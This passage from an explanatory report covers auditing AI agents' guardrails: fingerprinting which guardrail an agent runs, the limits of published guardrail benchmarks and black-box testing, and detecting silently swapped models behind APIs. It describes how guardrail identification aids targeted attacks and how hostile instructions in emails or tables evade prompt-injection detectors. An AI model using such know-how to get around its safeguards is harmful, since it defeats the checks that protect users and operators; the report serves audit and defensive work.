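The four candidate guardrails were WildGuard and three generations of Meta's LlamaGuard. The researchers placed ten guardrails in test agents: these four, two models derived from LlamaGuard, three sizes of Google's ShieldGemma, and GPT-4o instructed to act as a guardrail. With one unprotected agent, this made 11 agents for each of the two main models, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. AP-Test classified every agent correctly for every candidate, in both the input and the output position.

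Yang and colleagues report the individual scores for the agents built on Llama 3.1 in their workshop paper. In the table, as in the researchers' own scoring, a model derived from the candidate counts as a correct match.

| Candidate | Input test: lowest correct match | Input test: highest score for a wrong candidate | Output test: lowest correct match | Output test: highest score for a wrong candidate |
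|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| LlamaGuard | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| LlamaGuard2 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| LlamaGuard3 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 |

The scores of 1.00 in the input test are unsurprising, because two copies of the same classifier with the same settings should return the same verdicts on the same text. The low scores for wrong candidates are more informative, because they were not guaranteed.

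In the output test, an agent with LlamaGuard3 came close to the threshold on the LlamaGuard2 probes. It scored 0.44, the same as the score for 30 refusals in the worked example. With 50 probes, two or three more refusals would have produced a false match.

Yang and colleagues say their results are not sensitive to the threshold, because every correct match scored higher than every wrong candidate. On these agents, any threshold from 0.44 to 0.80 would have given perfect accuracy. But the verdicts also depend on λ. With λ at 1 and the threshold still at 0.5, the scores of 0.44 and 0.30 would have risen to 0.66 and 0.55, and AP-Test would have reported two guardrails that were not there. The match score removes the need for a collection of other models, but someone still has to choose λ and the threshold.

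The main model made almost no difference in the input test but mattered more in the output test, where it can change the text that reaches the guardrail. An agent with WildGuard scored 0.12 on the LlamaGuard3 probes when it ran on Llama 3.1 and 0.01 on GPT-4o. These differences were too small to change a verdict, but two main models are too few to show how large they can get.

A real agent may have guardrails at both ends, so the researchers also built 36 agents on Llama 3.1, covering every combination of six options at each end: the four candidates, the smallest ShieldGemma, and no guardrail. Accuracy was again perfect. The published scores, which are for LlamaGuard3, show that the tests distinguish the two positions. The input test scored 1.00 whenever LlamaGuard3 was at the input and 0.00 when it was only at the output. The output test scored 1.00 whenever LlamaGuard3 was at the output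 and at most 0.12 otherwise.

Yang and colleagues recommend stopping once the input test finds a match, since the candidate's identity is then known. An auditor may want to continue if the shop relies on its guardrail to keep other customers' addresses out of replies, because the guardrail may not check replies at all.

The quality of the probes matters as much as the scoring. Probes based on three different sets of questions gave similar results, with LlamaGuard3 flagging 66% to 76% of them and the other three candidates at most 4%. But when the researchers left out one part of their procedure, the probes no longer distinguished LlamaGuard3 from the others. Agents with WildGuard, LlamaGuard and LlamaGuard2 refused 94%, 98% and 78% of them, against 92% for the agent with LlamaGuard3. An auditor using these probes would conclude that almost every agent had LlamaGuard3. Before using any probes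 on the shop's agent, the auditor should try them on test agents whose guardrails are known.

### Derived models and new versions

A company can download an open guardrail and train it further on its own examples. Yang and colleagues consider this more practical than building one from scratch, so they designed AP-Test to recognise such derivatives too. NVIDIA trained two of the guardrails in the study, AegisDefensive and AegisPermissive, from LlamaGuard. On the LlamaGuard probes, AegisDefensive scored 1.00 in both the input and output tests, while AegisPermissive scored 0.81 in the input test and 0.96 in the output test.

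This makes the test more useful but its result less precise. LlamaGuard and AegisDefensive both score 1.00, so an auditor can't tell them apart by score. The distinction matters because derivatives can be very popular. AegisPermissive had 1,021,359 downloads in March 2025, about three times as many as LlamaGuard3. An auditor who gets a match should report "LlamaGuard or a model derived from it".

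Two derivatives of one model are also weak evidence about derivatives in general. A vendor that trained LlamaGuard heavily on retail complaints might change the model's mistakes enough to lower the score below 0.5. The auditor would then see no match, even though most of the product came from Meta.

A shared name, by contrast, is weak evidence that two guardrails will match. Meta used newer language models and larger datasets for later generations of LlamaGuard. In the input test, LlamaGuard2 scored 0.00 and LlamaGuard3 scored 0.16 on the original LlamaGuard's probes. An auditor who tests only for the original would miss both successors, and a match found in March may be out of date by June if the vendor has upgraded the guardrail.

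Settings can also matter. The researchers ran every guardrail with its default settings, but a company may change which kinds of content its guardrail blocks. *0%, 45%, or 99%* mentions a newer image guardrail that receives its list of forbidden content while running. Two companies could use identical copies of it and block quite different content.

### Guardrails that are not on the list

AP-Test checks for one candidate guardrail at a time, so a company's guardrail may not be among the candidates. The experiments included four such guardrails: the three ShieldGemma models and GPT-4o acting as a guardrail. All four correctly scored 0.00 on every set of probes, but so did the agent with no guardrail. From these scores alone, an auditor couldn't tell an agent protected by the largest ShieldGemma model from one with no protection.

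If none of the probes produces a match, the auditor can therefore conclude only that the agent runs none of the guardrails tested, provided the probes reached the guardrail's position intact. If Hackett and Garraghan's method has already detected a guardrail, the auditor can also conclude that the agent runs one that was not tested.

The list can't include a guardrail that its vendor only rents out, because the auditor needs full access to each candidate to prepare the probes and measure r_t. Yang and colleagues call identifying proprietary guardrails a separate, harder problem. They also exclude rule-based filters, such as a list of blocked words, and general models that a company has instructed to act as guardrails. OpenAI's refund example uses both of these kinds of check, so AP-Test would miss much of that agent's protection.

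The test agents were also much simpler than the refund agent. The researchers built them as chat systems from a main model and one or two guardrails, with no payment tool or permission check that could refuse a request independently of the guardrails. On their project page, Yang and colleagues describe AP-Test as a practical and reliable path to auditing real-world safety mechanisms. The experiments support this for an unmodified open guardrail in a simple chat system, but they included no commercial products.

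### The cost of a long list

An auditor could try to identify an unknown guardrail by testing more candidates. *CorrectGuard*, for example, used three open guardrails that AP-Test did not cover: Granite Guardian, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard.

Each extra candidate the auditor tests adds another chance of a false match. Suppose a wrong candidate matches 2% of the time and the auditor tries 20 candidates, none of which the agent runs. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. Testing each candidate at both the input and the output makes 40 tests and raises the chance to about 55%.

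The chance that a match is right also depends on what share of agents run a guardrail on the list. Suppose half of them do, an installed candidate always matches, and the auditor runs one test for each of the 20 candidates. If exactly one candidate matches, it is the right one about 71% of the time. If only one agent in five runs a guardrail on the list, that figure falls to about 38%.

The 2% is an assumption, and the experiments don't show whether it is too high or too low. The input tests on Llama 3.1 paired an agent with a wrong candidate 38 times and produced no false matches. If those pairings were a random sample, the true rate could still be as high as about 7.6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 20 tests would give at least one false match about 79% of the time. The GPT-4o runs add little evidence because they repeat the same pairings with almost the same scores.

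To keep the overall chance of a false match below 5% with 20 candidates, the auditor would need a false-match rate of about 0.25% per test. Showing that the rate is that low would take about 1,200 wrong pairings without a single false match. Long lists also require many messages. With 50 probes per test, testing 20 candidates at two positions takes 2,000 messages, not counting controls, which could easily trigger the provider's account monitoring.

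An auditor does better with a short list of candidates, each included for a reason. HubSpot, for example, names PurpleLlama, which includes the LlamaGuard models, as the guardrail for Breeze. Checking that statement takes only a few tests, and a match would be stronger evidence because the auditor already had a reason to expect it. The auditor can then test the same candidate with new probes. A second match would rule out luck in the first set of probes, but not an unknown guardrail that makes the same mistakes.

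### Why language models are easier to identify

Identifying a language model from its behaviour, which researchers call fingerprinting, is an older and easier problem. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) could tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy from as few as eight interactions. The method also works when the application has an unknown system prompt or adds documents to the request. The AP-Test experiments did not vary these conditions.

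The main reason is that a written answer carries much more information than a verdict. An auditor can recognize a model by its choice of words, its facts and its style. A guardrail returns only "safe" or "unsafe", so singling out one of 42 would take six questions even if each question split the remaining candidates in half. Real guardrails give the same verdict on most requests, so most questions split them far less evenly.

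Fingerprinting language models also becomes less accurate when researchers restrict the models' output. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a test that samples one token at a time from 165 models and compares how often each token appears. With all 40 of its questions, the test had an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that at one setting it wrongly accepted 7.3% of impostors and wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models. It assigned a model to the right family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. The task is different, but these results are a reason to doubt that perfect accuracy on ten guardrails would stay perfect on 165.

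Guardrails are easier to fingerprint than models in one respect, because many of them are more consistent. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) attributes the weakness of black-box fingerprinting partly to randomness in what models write. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, WildGuard and LlamaGuard3 each blocked the same number of requests regardless of the model behind it. A third guardrail, which writes out its verdict as a language model would, varied by one block in 100.

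An auditor might also identify a proprietary guardrail by adapting methods used on language models. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes methods that send the same requests to an unknown service and a known reference and compare the answers, without access to either model's weights. An auditor who suspected that the shop rented a particular vendor's guardrail could open an account with that vendor and compare the guardrail's verdicts with the agent's refusals. But the vendor may offer different settings to different customers, and the comparison would need the same controls as AP-Test.

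## What does knowing the guardrail add to an audit, and should it be secret?

Knowing which guardrail an agent runs helps an auditor decide what to test, but it doesn't show whether the agent is safe. A company has some reason to keep the guardrail's name from the public, but much less to keep it from its auditor.

In the shop's audit, the auditor should identify the guardrail after sending the harmless requests and before testing each layer. The harmless requests provide a baseline, which the auditor needs because a match depends on counting refusals and some agents refuse a lot anyway. Knowing the guardrail then helps the auditor plan the remaining tests. If it reads only text, for example, the auditor can spend more time on the photographs that customers send of broken parcels. The identification probes should come from a separate account, so that any restriction they trigger doesn't distort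 the later tests.

### What a name tells the auditor

If the vendor tells the shop that its product is built on LlamaGuard3, the auditor can check this with AP-Test. A match would support the claim but wouldn't show whether the vendor had trained the model further. A failed match wouldn't disprove the claim, because heavy retraining can hide a product's origin. The auditor would then ask the vendor for its records.

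Knowing which guardrail a system uses doesn't tell an auditor how it is configured. Wavestone's *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, a consultancy's comparison of cloud products, found that higher sensitivity settings caught more malicious prompts but also blocked more harmless ones. The instructions that accompany each message can matter too. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested five guardrails with seven instruction templates each. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the template, while Qwen3Guard-8B's varied by only one percentage point. *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports that many rented guardrails, including Microsoft's and Amazon's, return no confidence score. An auditor who sees only their verdicts can't tell how close they came to blocking a harmless message.

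Identifying the guardrail can also reveal that it is outdated. In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai tested open guardrails on instructions hidden in emails and tables. The first version of ProtectAI's detector caught 2% of the attacks in emails and the second caught 58%, so anyone still running the first would get almost no protection against those attacks. Upgrading would not solve the whole problem, because the second version caught only 4% of the attacks in tables. Yang and colleagues did not try AP-Test on these detectors, so an auditor would need to confirm that it can tell the two versions apart.

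Knowing a guardrail's name can help an auditor predict which media it doesn't cover. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, neither LlamaGuard3 nor WildGuard blocked any of the harmful requests sent as images, though LlamaGuard3 blocked 81 of the same 100 requests sent as text. With Pixtral-12B as the main model, a text-only guardrail barely changed the share of image requests that succeeded, while one that reads images cut it from 60% to 2%.

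The auditor still has to test such a prediction. The shop's harness might convert the words in a photograph to text before the guardrail reads them, which would close the gap. The main model might also refuse most of the requests by itself. The auditor also has to test the categories of harm listed in a guardrail's documentation, since the shop may have switched some off.

Language coverage is harder to predict from documentation. Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* gave guardrails the same policy in English and in Farsi and had them score chatbot answers to 30 questions about asylum, each asked in both languages. Changing only the policy's language moved scores from a guardrail called Glider by at least two points on a five-point scale in 36% to 53% of cases. Scores from another guardrail, FlowJudge, moved that much in at most 3.3% of cases, though the researchers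 suspect this is because it was lenient in both languages. They ran Glider and FlowJudge only once each, so some of Glider's changes may be random. An auditor who found Glider in an agent for Farsi speakers would still have good reason to test Farsi early.

### One guardrail behind many agents

An auditor who examines several companies' agents may find the same guardrail in many of them, so a flaw found in one is worth checking for in the others. Related guardrails can share flaws too. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found a weakness in several guardrail families. It appears linked to their training data and was much less pronounced in two guardrails trained on different data.

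The auditor also learns less from repeated passes when agents share a guardrail. Suppose the guardrails in ten agents all stop the same hostile message, but eight of the agents run identical copies with identical settings. The auditor has seen only three different guardrails pass. The same problem arises if the auditor's own tools use the guardrail they are meant to check.

Agents that share a guardrail may not be equally exposed. A flaw that lets a hostile message through could cost one shop thousands of dollars and cost another nothing because its code holds every payment for approval. Download counts can't show how many agents share a guardrail, because one company may download it many times and another may never deploy its copy.

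### Detecting unlicensed use

Yang and colleagues suggest that a guardrail's owner could use AP-Test to find companies that use the guardrail without permission. The owner has full access to it, so it could prepare probes even if it never released the guardrail. Lack of this access is the main obstacle for outside auditors of proprietary guardrails.

A match would still be weak evidence of wrongdoing. It can't distinguish a licensed copy from an unlicensed one, and two guardrails trained on similar data might make similar mistakes. The experiments didn't test an independently built imitation of a candidate guardrail, so they don't show how often one would cause a false match. An owner could reasonably use a match to ask for purchase records or a licence, but would need evidence such as copied files to prove wrongdoing.

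### Why published scores don't settle the matter

Even when an auditor knows which guardrail is in use, looking up its score instead of measuring its performance is risky, as Young's results show. He tested ten open guardrails on 1,445 prompts, and their accuracy ranged from 38.0% to 85.3%. The most accurate, Qwen3Guard-8B, scored 91.0% on prompts from public collections but 33.8% on 145 prompts newly written for the study.

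Young suggests that guardrails may have learned the public prompts during training. But for some guardrails, part of the drop in scores on the new prompts comes from the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts. More than a third of the public prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the 145 new ones, so a guardrail that lets nearly everything through would score much better on the public set.

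LlamaGuard-3-8B caught 21.8% of harmful prompts overall and passed 97.3% of harmless ones. At those rates in both sets, it would have scored about 51% on the public prompts and 27% on the new ones. It actually scored 51.1% and 24.8%, so the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts explains most of its fall. The mix explains only about three points of Qwen3Guard-8B's 57-point fall. The rest of that fall reflects worse performance on the new prompts, although the reason could be their style rather than memorised test data.

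IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B shows how much a ranking can depend on the test. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that the model placed in the top three on GuardBench, a set of 40 datasets assembled by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In Young's test it came seventh of ten, with a score of 55.5%. It handled 49.9% of the harmful prompts correctly but let only 12.5% through. The rest apparently produced outputs that Young's program couldn't parse as a clear verdict, including some in which the guardrail answered the request instead of classifying it. Anyone who runs this guardrail needs to know whether their harness blocks or passes a message when the verdict is unclear.

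The variation continues when the content changes from chat messages to the material that agents read.

| Guardrail, in Mozilla.ai's tests | F1 on emails | F1 on tables |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Sentinel | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Deepset | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| A detector that flags everything (calculated) | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Sentinel and PIGuard look equally good on emails, but the published figures imply that Sentinel wrongly flagged about 6% of harmless texts and PIGuard about 26%. Deepset's detector caught every attack but also flagged more than half of the harmless texts. It scored higher on tables only because that test contained twice as many attacks. The harmless texts were ordinary prompts rather than emails or tables, so the results don't show how often these guardrails would block a customer's harmless email.

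Mozilla.ai also tested whether two adjustable guardrails could judge if an agent's tool calls were correct, a task neither was built for. The better one reached an F1 score of 0.50 after the testers gave it examples, and its verdicts often changed when they repeated the test.

Skill at catching hostile chat messages may not predict skill at checking tool calls. In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 general language models and seven specialised guardrails on records of agents using tools. Performance correlated strongly (0.79) with the ability to handle structured data, but almost not at all with resistance to jailbreaks. The general models consistently beat the specialised guardrails. *ToolSafe* (2026) found that most guardrails recognised unsafe tool calls when the user had asked for something malicious, but did much worse when the cause was prompt injection. This matters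 for the refund agent because a hostile email could prompt a payment that looks normal.

The main model can also affect which kind of check works better. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 made unsafe tool calls in 2.4% of cases when the guardrail checked only text, and in 6.8% when it checked each action before it ran. With GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, checking text helped very little and checking actions worked better. A shop that changes its main model therefore can't assume that its guardrail's earlier results still apply.

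Some published comparisons also come from people with a product to promote. *ToolSafe*, *StepGuard* (2026) and *GuardNet* (2026) each report serious gaps in existing guardrails and propose a new guardrail. In *GuardNet*, ProtectAI's second version scored an F1 of 1.000 on one test and 0.000 on another, which used harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Young describes these requests as explicit and direct. A prompt injection detector might be right not to flag them as injections, so the zero may reflect a mismatch between the tool and the task. *BELLS-O*, by Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, describes existing benchmarks as often vendor-biased and offers an independent comparison of 28 systems from 17 providers.

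An auditor can still use published scores to choose tests. Sentinel's result on tables, for example, is a good reason to put a hostile instruction in a test spreadsheet. But the scores can't replace error rates measured on the shop's own system.

### Is identification necessary?

An auditor could measure whether the agent prevents harm without identifying its guardrail. If the criterion is that no refund above $50 goes out without approval, the guardrail's name doesn't affect the verdict. The guardrail may not be what makes the agent safe. If the owner cooperates, asking for the name is quicker and more informative than probing the agent, since the owner can also provide the version and settings.

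This objection is largely right for an audit with inside access. The auditor should first ask which guardrail is deployed and use AP-Test, if at all, to check the answer. Even that check adds little if the auditor can read the configuration and watch the harness call the guardrail.

Identifying the guardrail is more useful when the agent's owner won't say what it is or doesn't know. The shop rents its guardrail, and the vendor may never have told it which open model the product is based on. A company that builds its agent on a platform may know even less. Identification can then give an outside auditor a lead that would take many more tests to find from the agent's behaviour alone. But it works only if the auditor has a copy of the guardrail or a closely related model, so it will fail for many of the owners who are least able to answer.

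Measurement also can't cover everything. An auditor who sends 500 messages in English learns little about how the guardrail handles Farsi, and knowing which guardrail is in use may be the only clue that Farsi needs testing.

### The argument over secrecy

Yang and colleagues conclude their paper by calling for techniques that make guardrails harder to identify and get around. They start from the premise that knowing the guardrail helps an attacker, and they cite earlier work in which attacks designed for a particular guardrail outperformed attacks made without that knowledge. The premise is plausible, but the AP-Test experiments measured identification, not whether attacks succeeded more often afterwards. An attacker who knows that an agent runs an open guardrail can study a copy in private, but the advantage should be smaller for a rented guardrail, because knowing its name doesn't give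 the attacker a copy.

AP-Test is evidence against the next premise, that a company can keep the guardrail's name secret. It was right every time on open guardrails in simple chat systems. Testing for four candidates at both the input and the output takes about 400 messages, which a determined attacker could send. An attacker could also guess, because a few open guardrails are very popular. Secrecy is more likely to last for a proprietary guardrail that outsiders cannot copy, but the name of such a guardrail is also the least useful to an attacker.

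The argument also holds only if secrecy does more good than harm. If the shop makes all its refusals look alike, attackers learn less from them, but so do outside auditors trying to work out which layer failed. When the guardrail is secret, buyers also can't check a supplier's claims, and researchers who find a flaw in a guardrail can't tell which agents it affects.

Security engineers have a general reason to distrust secrecy about guardrails. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, so that only the key has to be secret. If a key leaks, its owner can replace it without redesigning the system.

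An open guardrail has no equivalent of a key. The shop could retrain its copy, but AP-Test still recognised two retrained versions of LlamaGuard. By Kerckhoffs's standard, the shop should therefore assume that attackers know its guardrail and rely on other layers to prevent serious losses. The coded $50 limit meets this standard because an attacker who knows about it can ask for $49 but still can't get $400 without approval.

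But Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't require the shop to publish the guardrail's name. Secrecy can still be useful if it slows attackers down, and 400 unusual messages give the shop's monitoring a chance to notice the attack. The shop shouldn't count secrecy as a protective layer, though, or accept a weak guardrail because few people know about it.

### Telling the auditor but not the public

A sensible compromise is to tell the auditor everything and the public less. Even if the law doesn't require it, the shop can sign a confidentiality agreement with the auditor and disclose the guardrail's name, version, instruction template, thresholds, enabled categories and any later training. The auditor can check these details against the running system, and attackers gain nothing unless the auditor leaks them.

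The public summary could omit the guardrail's name and still describe what it checks, how often it errs and when the auditor tested it. These details are more useful to a customer than the name, but some are also more useful to an attacker, since "does not check images" reveals a gap. The shop should fix such a gap before disclosing it, or publish only a general description until it is fixed.

Under this arrangement, independent researchers can run only black-box tests, and customers have to trust an auditor whom the shop may be paying. If the auditor finds a flaw in a guardrail that hundreds of agents share, confidentiality can also stop a warning from reaching the other companies that use it. The agreement should therefore let the auditor report the flaw to the guardrail's developer without naming the shop, so that the developer can fix it and warn its other users.

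## How much can queries alone prove?

An auditor who can only query an agent can prove that it fails and estimate how often, but can't prove that it never fails or that it will behave the same way next week. Independent researchers usually have only queries to work with, and even an invited auditor depends on them for any component whose vendor won't allow inspection.

### What a clean run of tests leaves open

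Suppose an auditor sends the refund agent n hostile requests and none succeeds. If each request independently has a chance p of succeeding, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is the largest p that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n, or about 1% after 300 clean trials.

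At a 1% failure rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

The second row holds for any number of trials. Even if none of the auditor's requests get through, an attacker with the same number of attempts could still have a 95% chance of getting through. To rule that out, the auditor has to send far more requests than the attacker would. These are worst cases, and the true failure rate may be zero.

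The bound also covers only the kind of request the auditor sampled. Three hundred messages sent through the web chat without a failure are no evidence about text planted on a courier's tracking page. Attackers also don't pick their messages at random from the auditor's list. In studies where attackers could adapt to a defence, they repeatedly broke ones that had stopped nearly everything in a fixed test set.

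### Repeated trials and random variation

A language model's output is partly random, so it may refuse a message nine times out of ten and comply the other time. An auditor who sends that message once has a 90% chance of missing the problem, and would need to send it 29 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once.

Developers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At zero, the model should always produce the word it rates most likely, but the output of commercial services often varies even then. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, sent very short prompts three times each to 131 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve models. On 78% of the endpoints, at least one prompt produced different first words at temperature zero. An agent can vary even more, because one different word early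 on can lead to a different tool call.

Repeating a message can provide less evidence than sending a new one. Suppose the auditor's 300 trials consist of 30 messages sent ten times each. If the ten results for each message were always identical, the auditor would effectively have only 30 trials, and the bound would be 9.5% instead of 1%. If results for the same message had a correlation of 0.5, the usual correction would divide 300 by 5.5, leaving about 55 effective trials and a bound of about 5.5%.

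A consistent guardrail treats identical messages the same way, so sending one message ten times tests it only once. The auditor should repeat messages to measure the model's randomness and write new ones to test the guardrail.

The number of attempts also affects whether an attack counts as successful. Pirch and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. Under that rule, an attack that works 20% of the time would count as successful 49% of the time. A report should therefore give both the success rate per attempt and the number of attempts.

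### When the judge makes mistakes

In large tests, the judge that decides whether each answer was harmful is usually another language model. Suppose the auditor sends 1,000 hostile requests and the agent gives 20 harmful answers, a true failure rate of 2%. If the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones, it will flag about 18 harmful answers and 29 harmless ones. The auditor would then report a failure rate of 4.7%, more than double the true rate.

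If the auditor knows the judge's error rates, a simple formula corrects the result:

true rate = (share flagged − judge's false positive rate) / (share of harmful answers caught − judge's false positive rate)

Here, the corrected failure rate is (0.047 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03), or about 2%. But when failures are rare, the correction is very sensitive to the judge's false positive rate. The same 47 flags would imply a failure rate of about 3% if the false positive rate were 2%, and less than 1% if it were 4%.

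The auditor can measure the judge's errors by having people read a random sample of its decisions, including answers it did not flag. The 3/n rule applies here too. If people read 300 unflagged answers and find nothing harmful, up to about 1% of the unflagged answers could still be harmful.

A clean result is also weaker evidence if the judge misses some harmful answers. If the judge catches only 80% of them and flags none in 300 answers, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers rises from 1% to 1.25%. For payments, the auditor can avoid this problem by checking the test payment system instead of relying on a judge to interpret the chat.

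### Why the auditor needs harmless requests too

A clean run means little unless the auditor also sends enough harmless requests to measure false positives. In the shop's audit, the agent refused six of 200 honest claims, or 3%. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. For a shop with 10,000 honest claims a month, that could mean about 100 to 600 wrongly refused customers.

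It isn't always obvious which refusals are mistakes. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that Uber runs in front of its customer-facing agents. It checks both whether a request is malicious and whether it fits the agent's job. The test set includes ordinary requests, attacks and harmless questions outside the agent's job, such as medical questions put to a ride-booking assistant. The guardrail caught 93.5% of the off-topic questions, against 57.3% for a general language model acting as a guardrail, though the same team built both the guardrail and the test.

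Uber lets each agent's owner choose whether the agent refuses off-topic questions. If the refund agent refuses a request for a recipe, the auditor has to ask the shop whether it chose that setting before counting the refusal as a false positive.

### Changes that nobody announces

Uber keeps refining its guardrail with signals from live traffic, so a measured error rate can go out of date even though the product's name stays the same. The model, the system prompt and the shop's own settings can also change, and outsiders may not be told about any of these changes.

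Some changes are accidents. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates altered the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. They also cite faults at Anthropic that year that degraded Claude's answers and went undetected for weeks. At their peak, these faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

To find such changes cheaply, the team looks for prompts where two words are almost equally likely to begin the model's answer. At temperature zero, the service then returns sometimes one word and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model tends to make one word more likely, and then only that word appears. The auditor records 50 answers to each of five such prompts and later collects three new answers to each.

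Three answers to one prompt would prove little, because all three would match by chance 25% of the time if the two words were equally likely. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about one in 1,000.

The researchers tested the method on nine open models that they had altered. It gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 90% of the time, and it often detected a change as small as a single step of further training. Checking one endpoint every hour for a year would cost about $2.20 at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

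The team then monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one. If endpoints kept changing at that rate, nearly half would change within three months. But that estimate rests on only 23 days of data, and the method can't distinguish important changes from trivial ones.

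An even cheaper method works for services that reveal the probability of each word. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, compare average probabilities over time using one word of output per request. They say this costs a thousandth as much as earlier methods. Many services don't release these probabilities, and neither does the refund agent's chat window.

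### Is the provider serving the model it advertises?

A company that rents out models can save money by quietly answering with a cheaper one, or by quantising the model, which means storing its weights with less numerical precision. An auditor can look for either by comparing the service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The auditor sends the same prompts to both systems and counts the positions at which two answers have the same character or word piece. The test statistic is the average match within the first system plus the average match within the second, minus twice the average match between them. Suppose two answers from the same system match at 12 positions on average. If answers from different systems also match at 12, the statistic is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they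 match at only 9, it is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To check whether chance could produce such a value, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two groups and recalculates the statistic.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models. Power is the chance that a test detects a real difference. The researchers then tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published models. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses this connection and says that none of the companies saw the results before publication.

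A difference in outputs doesn't prove that a company swapped the model. It may instead have quantised the model, handled a setting incorrectly or added a system prompt. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran small open models with three added system prompts, one of them a single space. *Model Equality Testing* raised an alarm in ten of 15 cases, although the model was unchanged each time.

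The paper's own test checks which tool a model picks when several would do the job equally well, such as three calendar tools with different names. It uses 20 such tasks with 50 trials each, or 1,000 queries. It told apart all 630 pairs of different models and raised a false alarm in one of the 15 cases with added prompts. That is about 7%, but with so few cases the true rate could be above 30%.

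This insensitivity helps an auditor check the model's identity. But an auditor of the whole agent would want to know if a new system prompt removed the shop's refund rules.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use simpler questions, such as asking a model to choose from a list of numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others. If the advertised model picks 7 60% of the time, 50 genuine answers should contain about 30 sevens, give or take seven. A service that returns only 15 is probably running a different model or different settings. The team tested four advertised models against up to 15 substitutes. With five questions asked 50 times each, the test made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time for each advertised model. One audit cost less than five cents. Miao and colleagues also found that changed settings could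 set off the test even when the model was the same, and they say the test can't identify the cause of a difference.

### When only some requests go to a cheaper model

A dishonest provider can make detection harder by replacing only some of the answers. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for this case. The researchers, who work for a company called TokenRhythm Technologies, run their own copy of the advertised model and measure how surprising each returned answer would be if that model had written it. The score for an answer is:

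z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

An honest provider may use an unusual temperature, which shifts all the scores together, so the test first finds the temperature that best centres the whole batch. It then counts the answers whose scores are still above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would normally produce.

If a provider replaces 10% of 200 answers, about 20 come from the cheaper model. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, one of the study's two advertised models, the alarm threshold was seven, so at least eight answers had to look unusual to trigger it. A cheaper model closely related to the advertised one might not produce that many.

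The results varied a lot for this reason. Across 16 combinations of substitute, advertised model and request style, the median power was 99% with 200 requests. But when the substitute was the previous release of Qwen, served from its developer's own platform, and the answers were long, the power never exceeded 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints that the researchers treated as honest, though they couldn't inspect those endpoints to confirm this.

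| Test | What it compares | Queries per audit | Best evidence | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Text of the answers | About 250 | 77.4% median power against altered models | Answers from a trusted copy |
| Wang and colleagues | Choice of tools | 1,000 | Told apart all 630 pairs of models | A trusted copy or official service |
| Miao and colleagues | Answers to five simple choices | 250 | Over 99.5% correct for four advertised models | Answers from a trusted service |
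| Mei and colleagues | Surprise of each answer | 200 | 99% median power when 10% of answers are replaced | The model's weights |
| Chauvin and colleagues | First words over time | 15 per check | Lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints | Earlier answers from the same endpoint |

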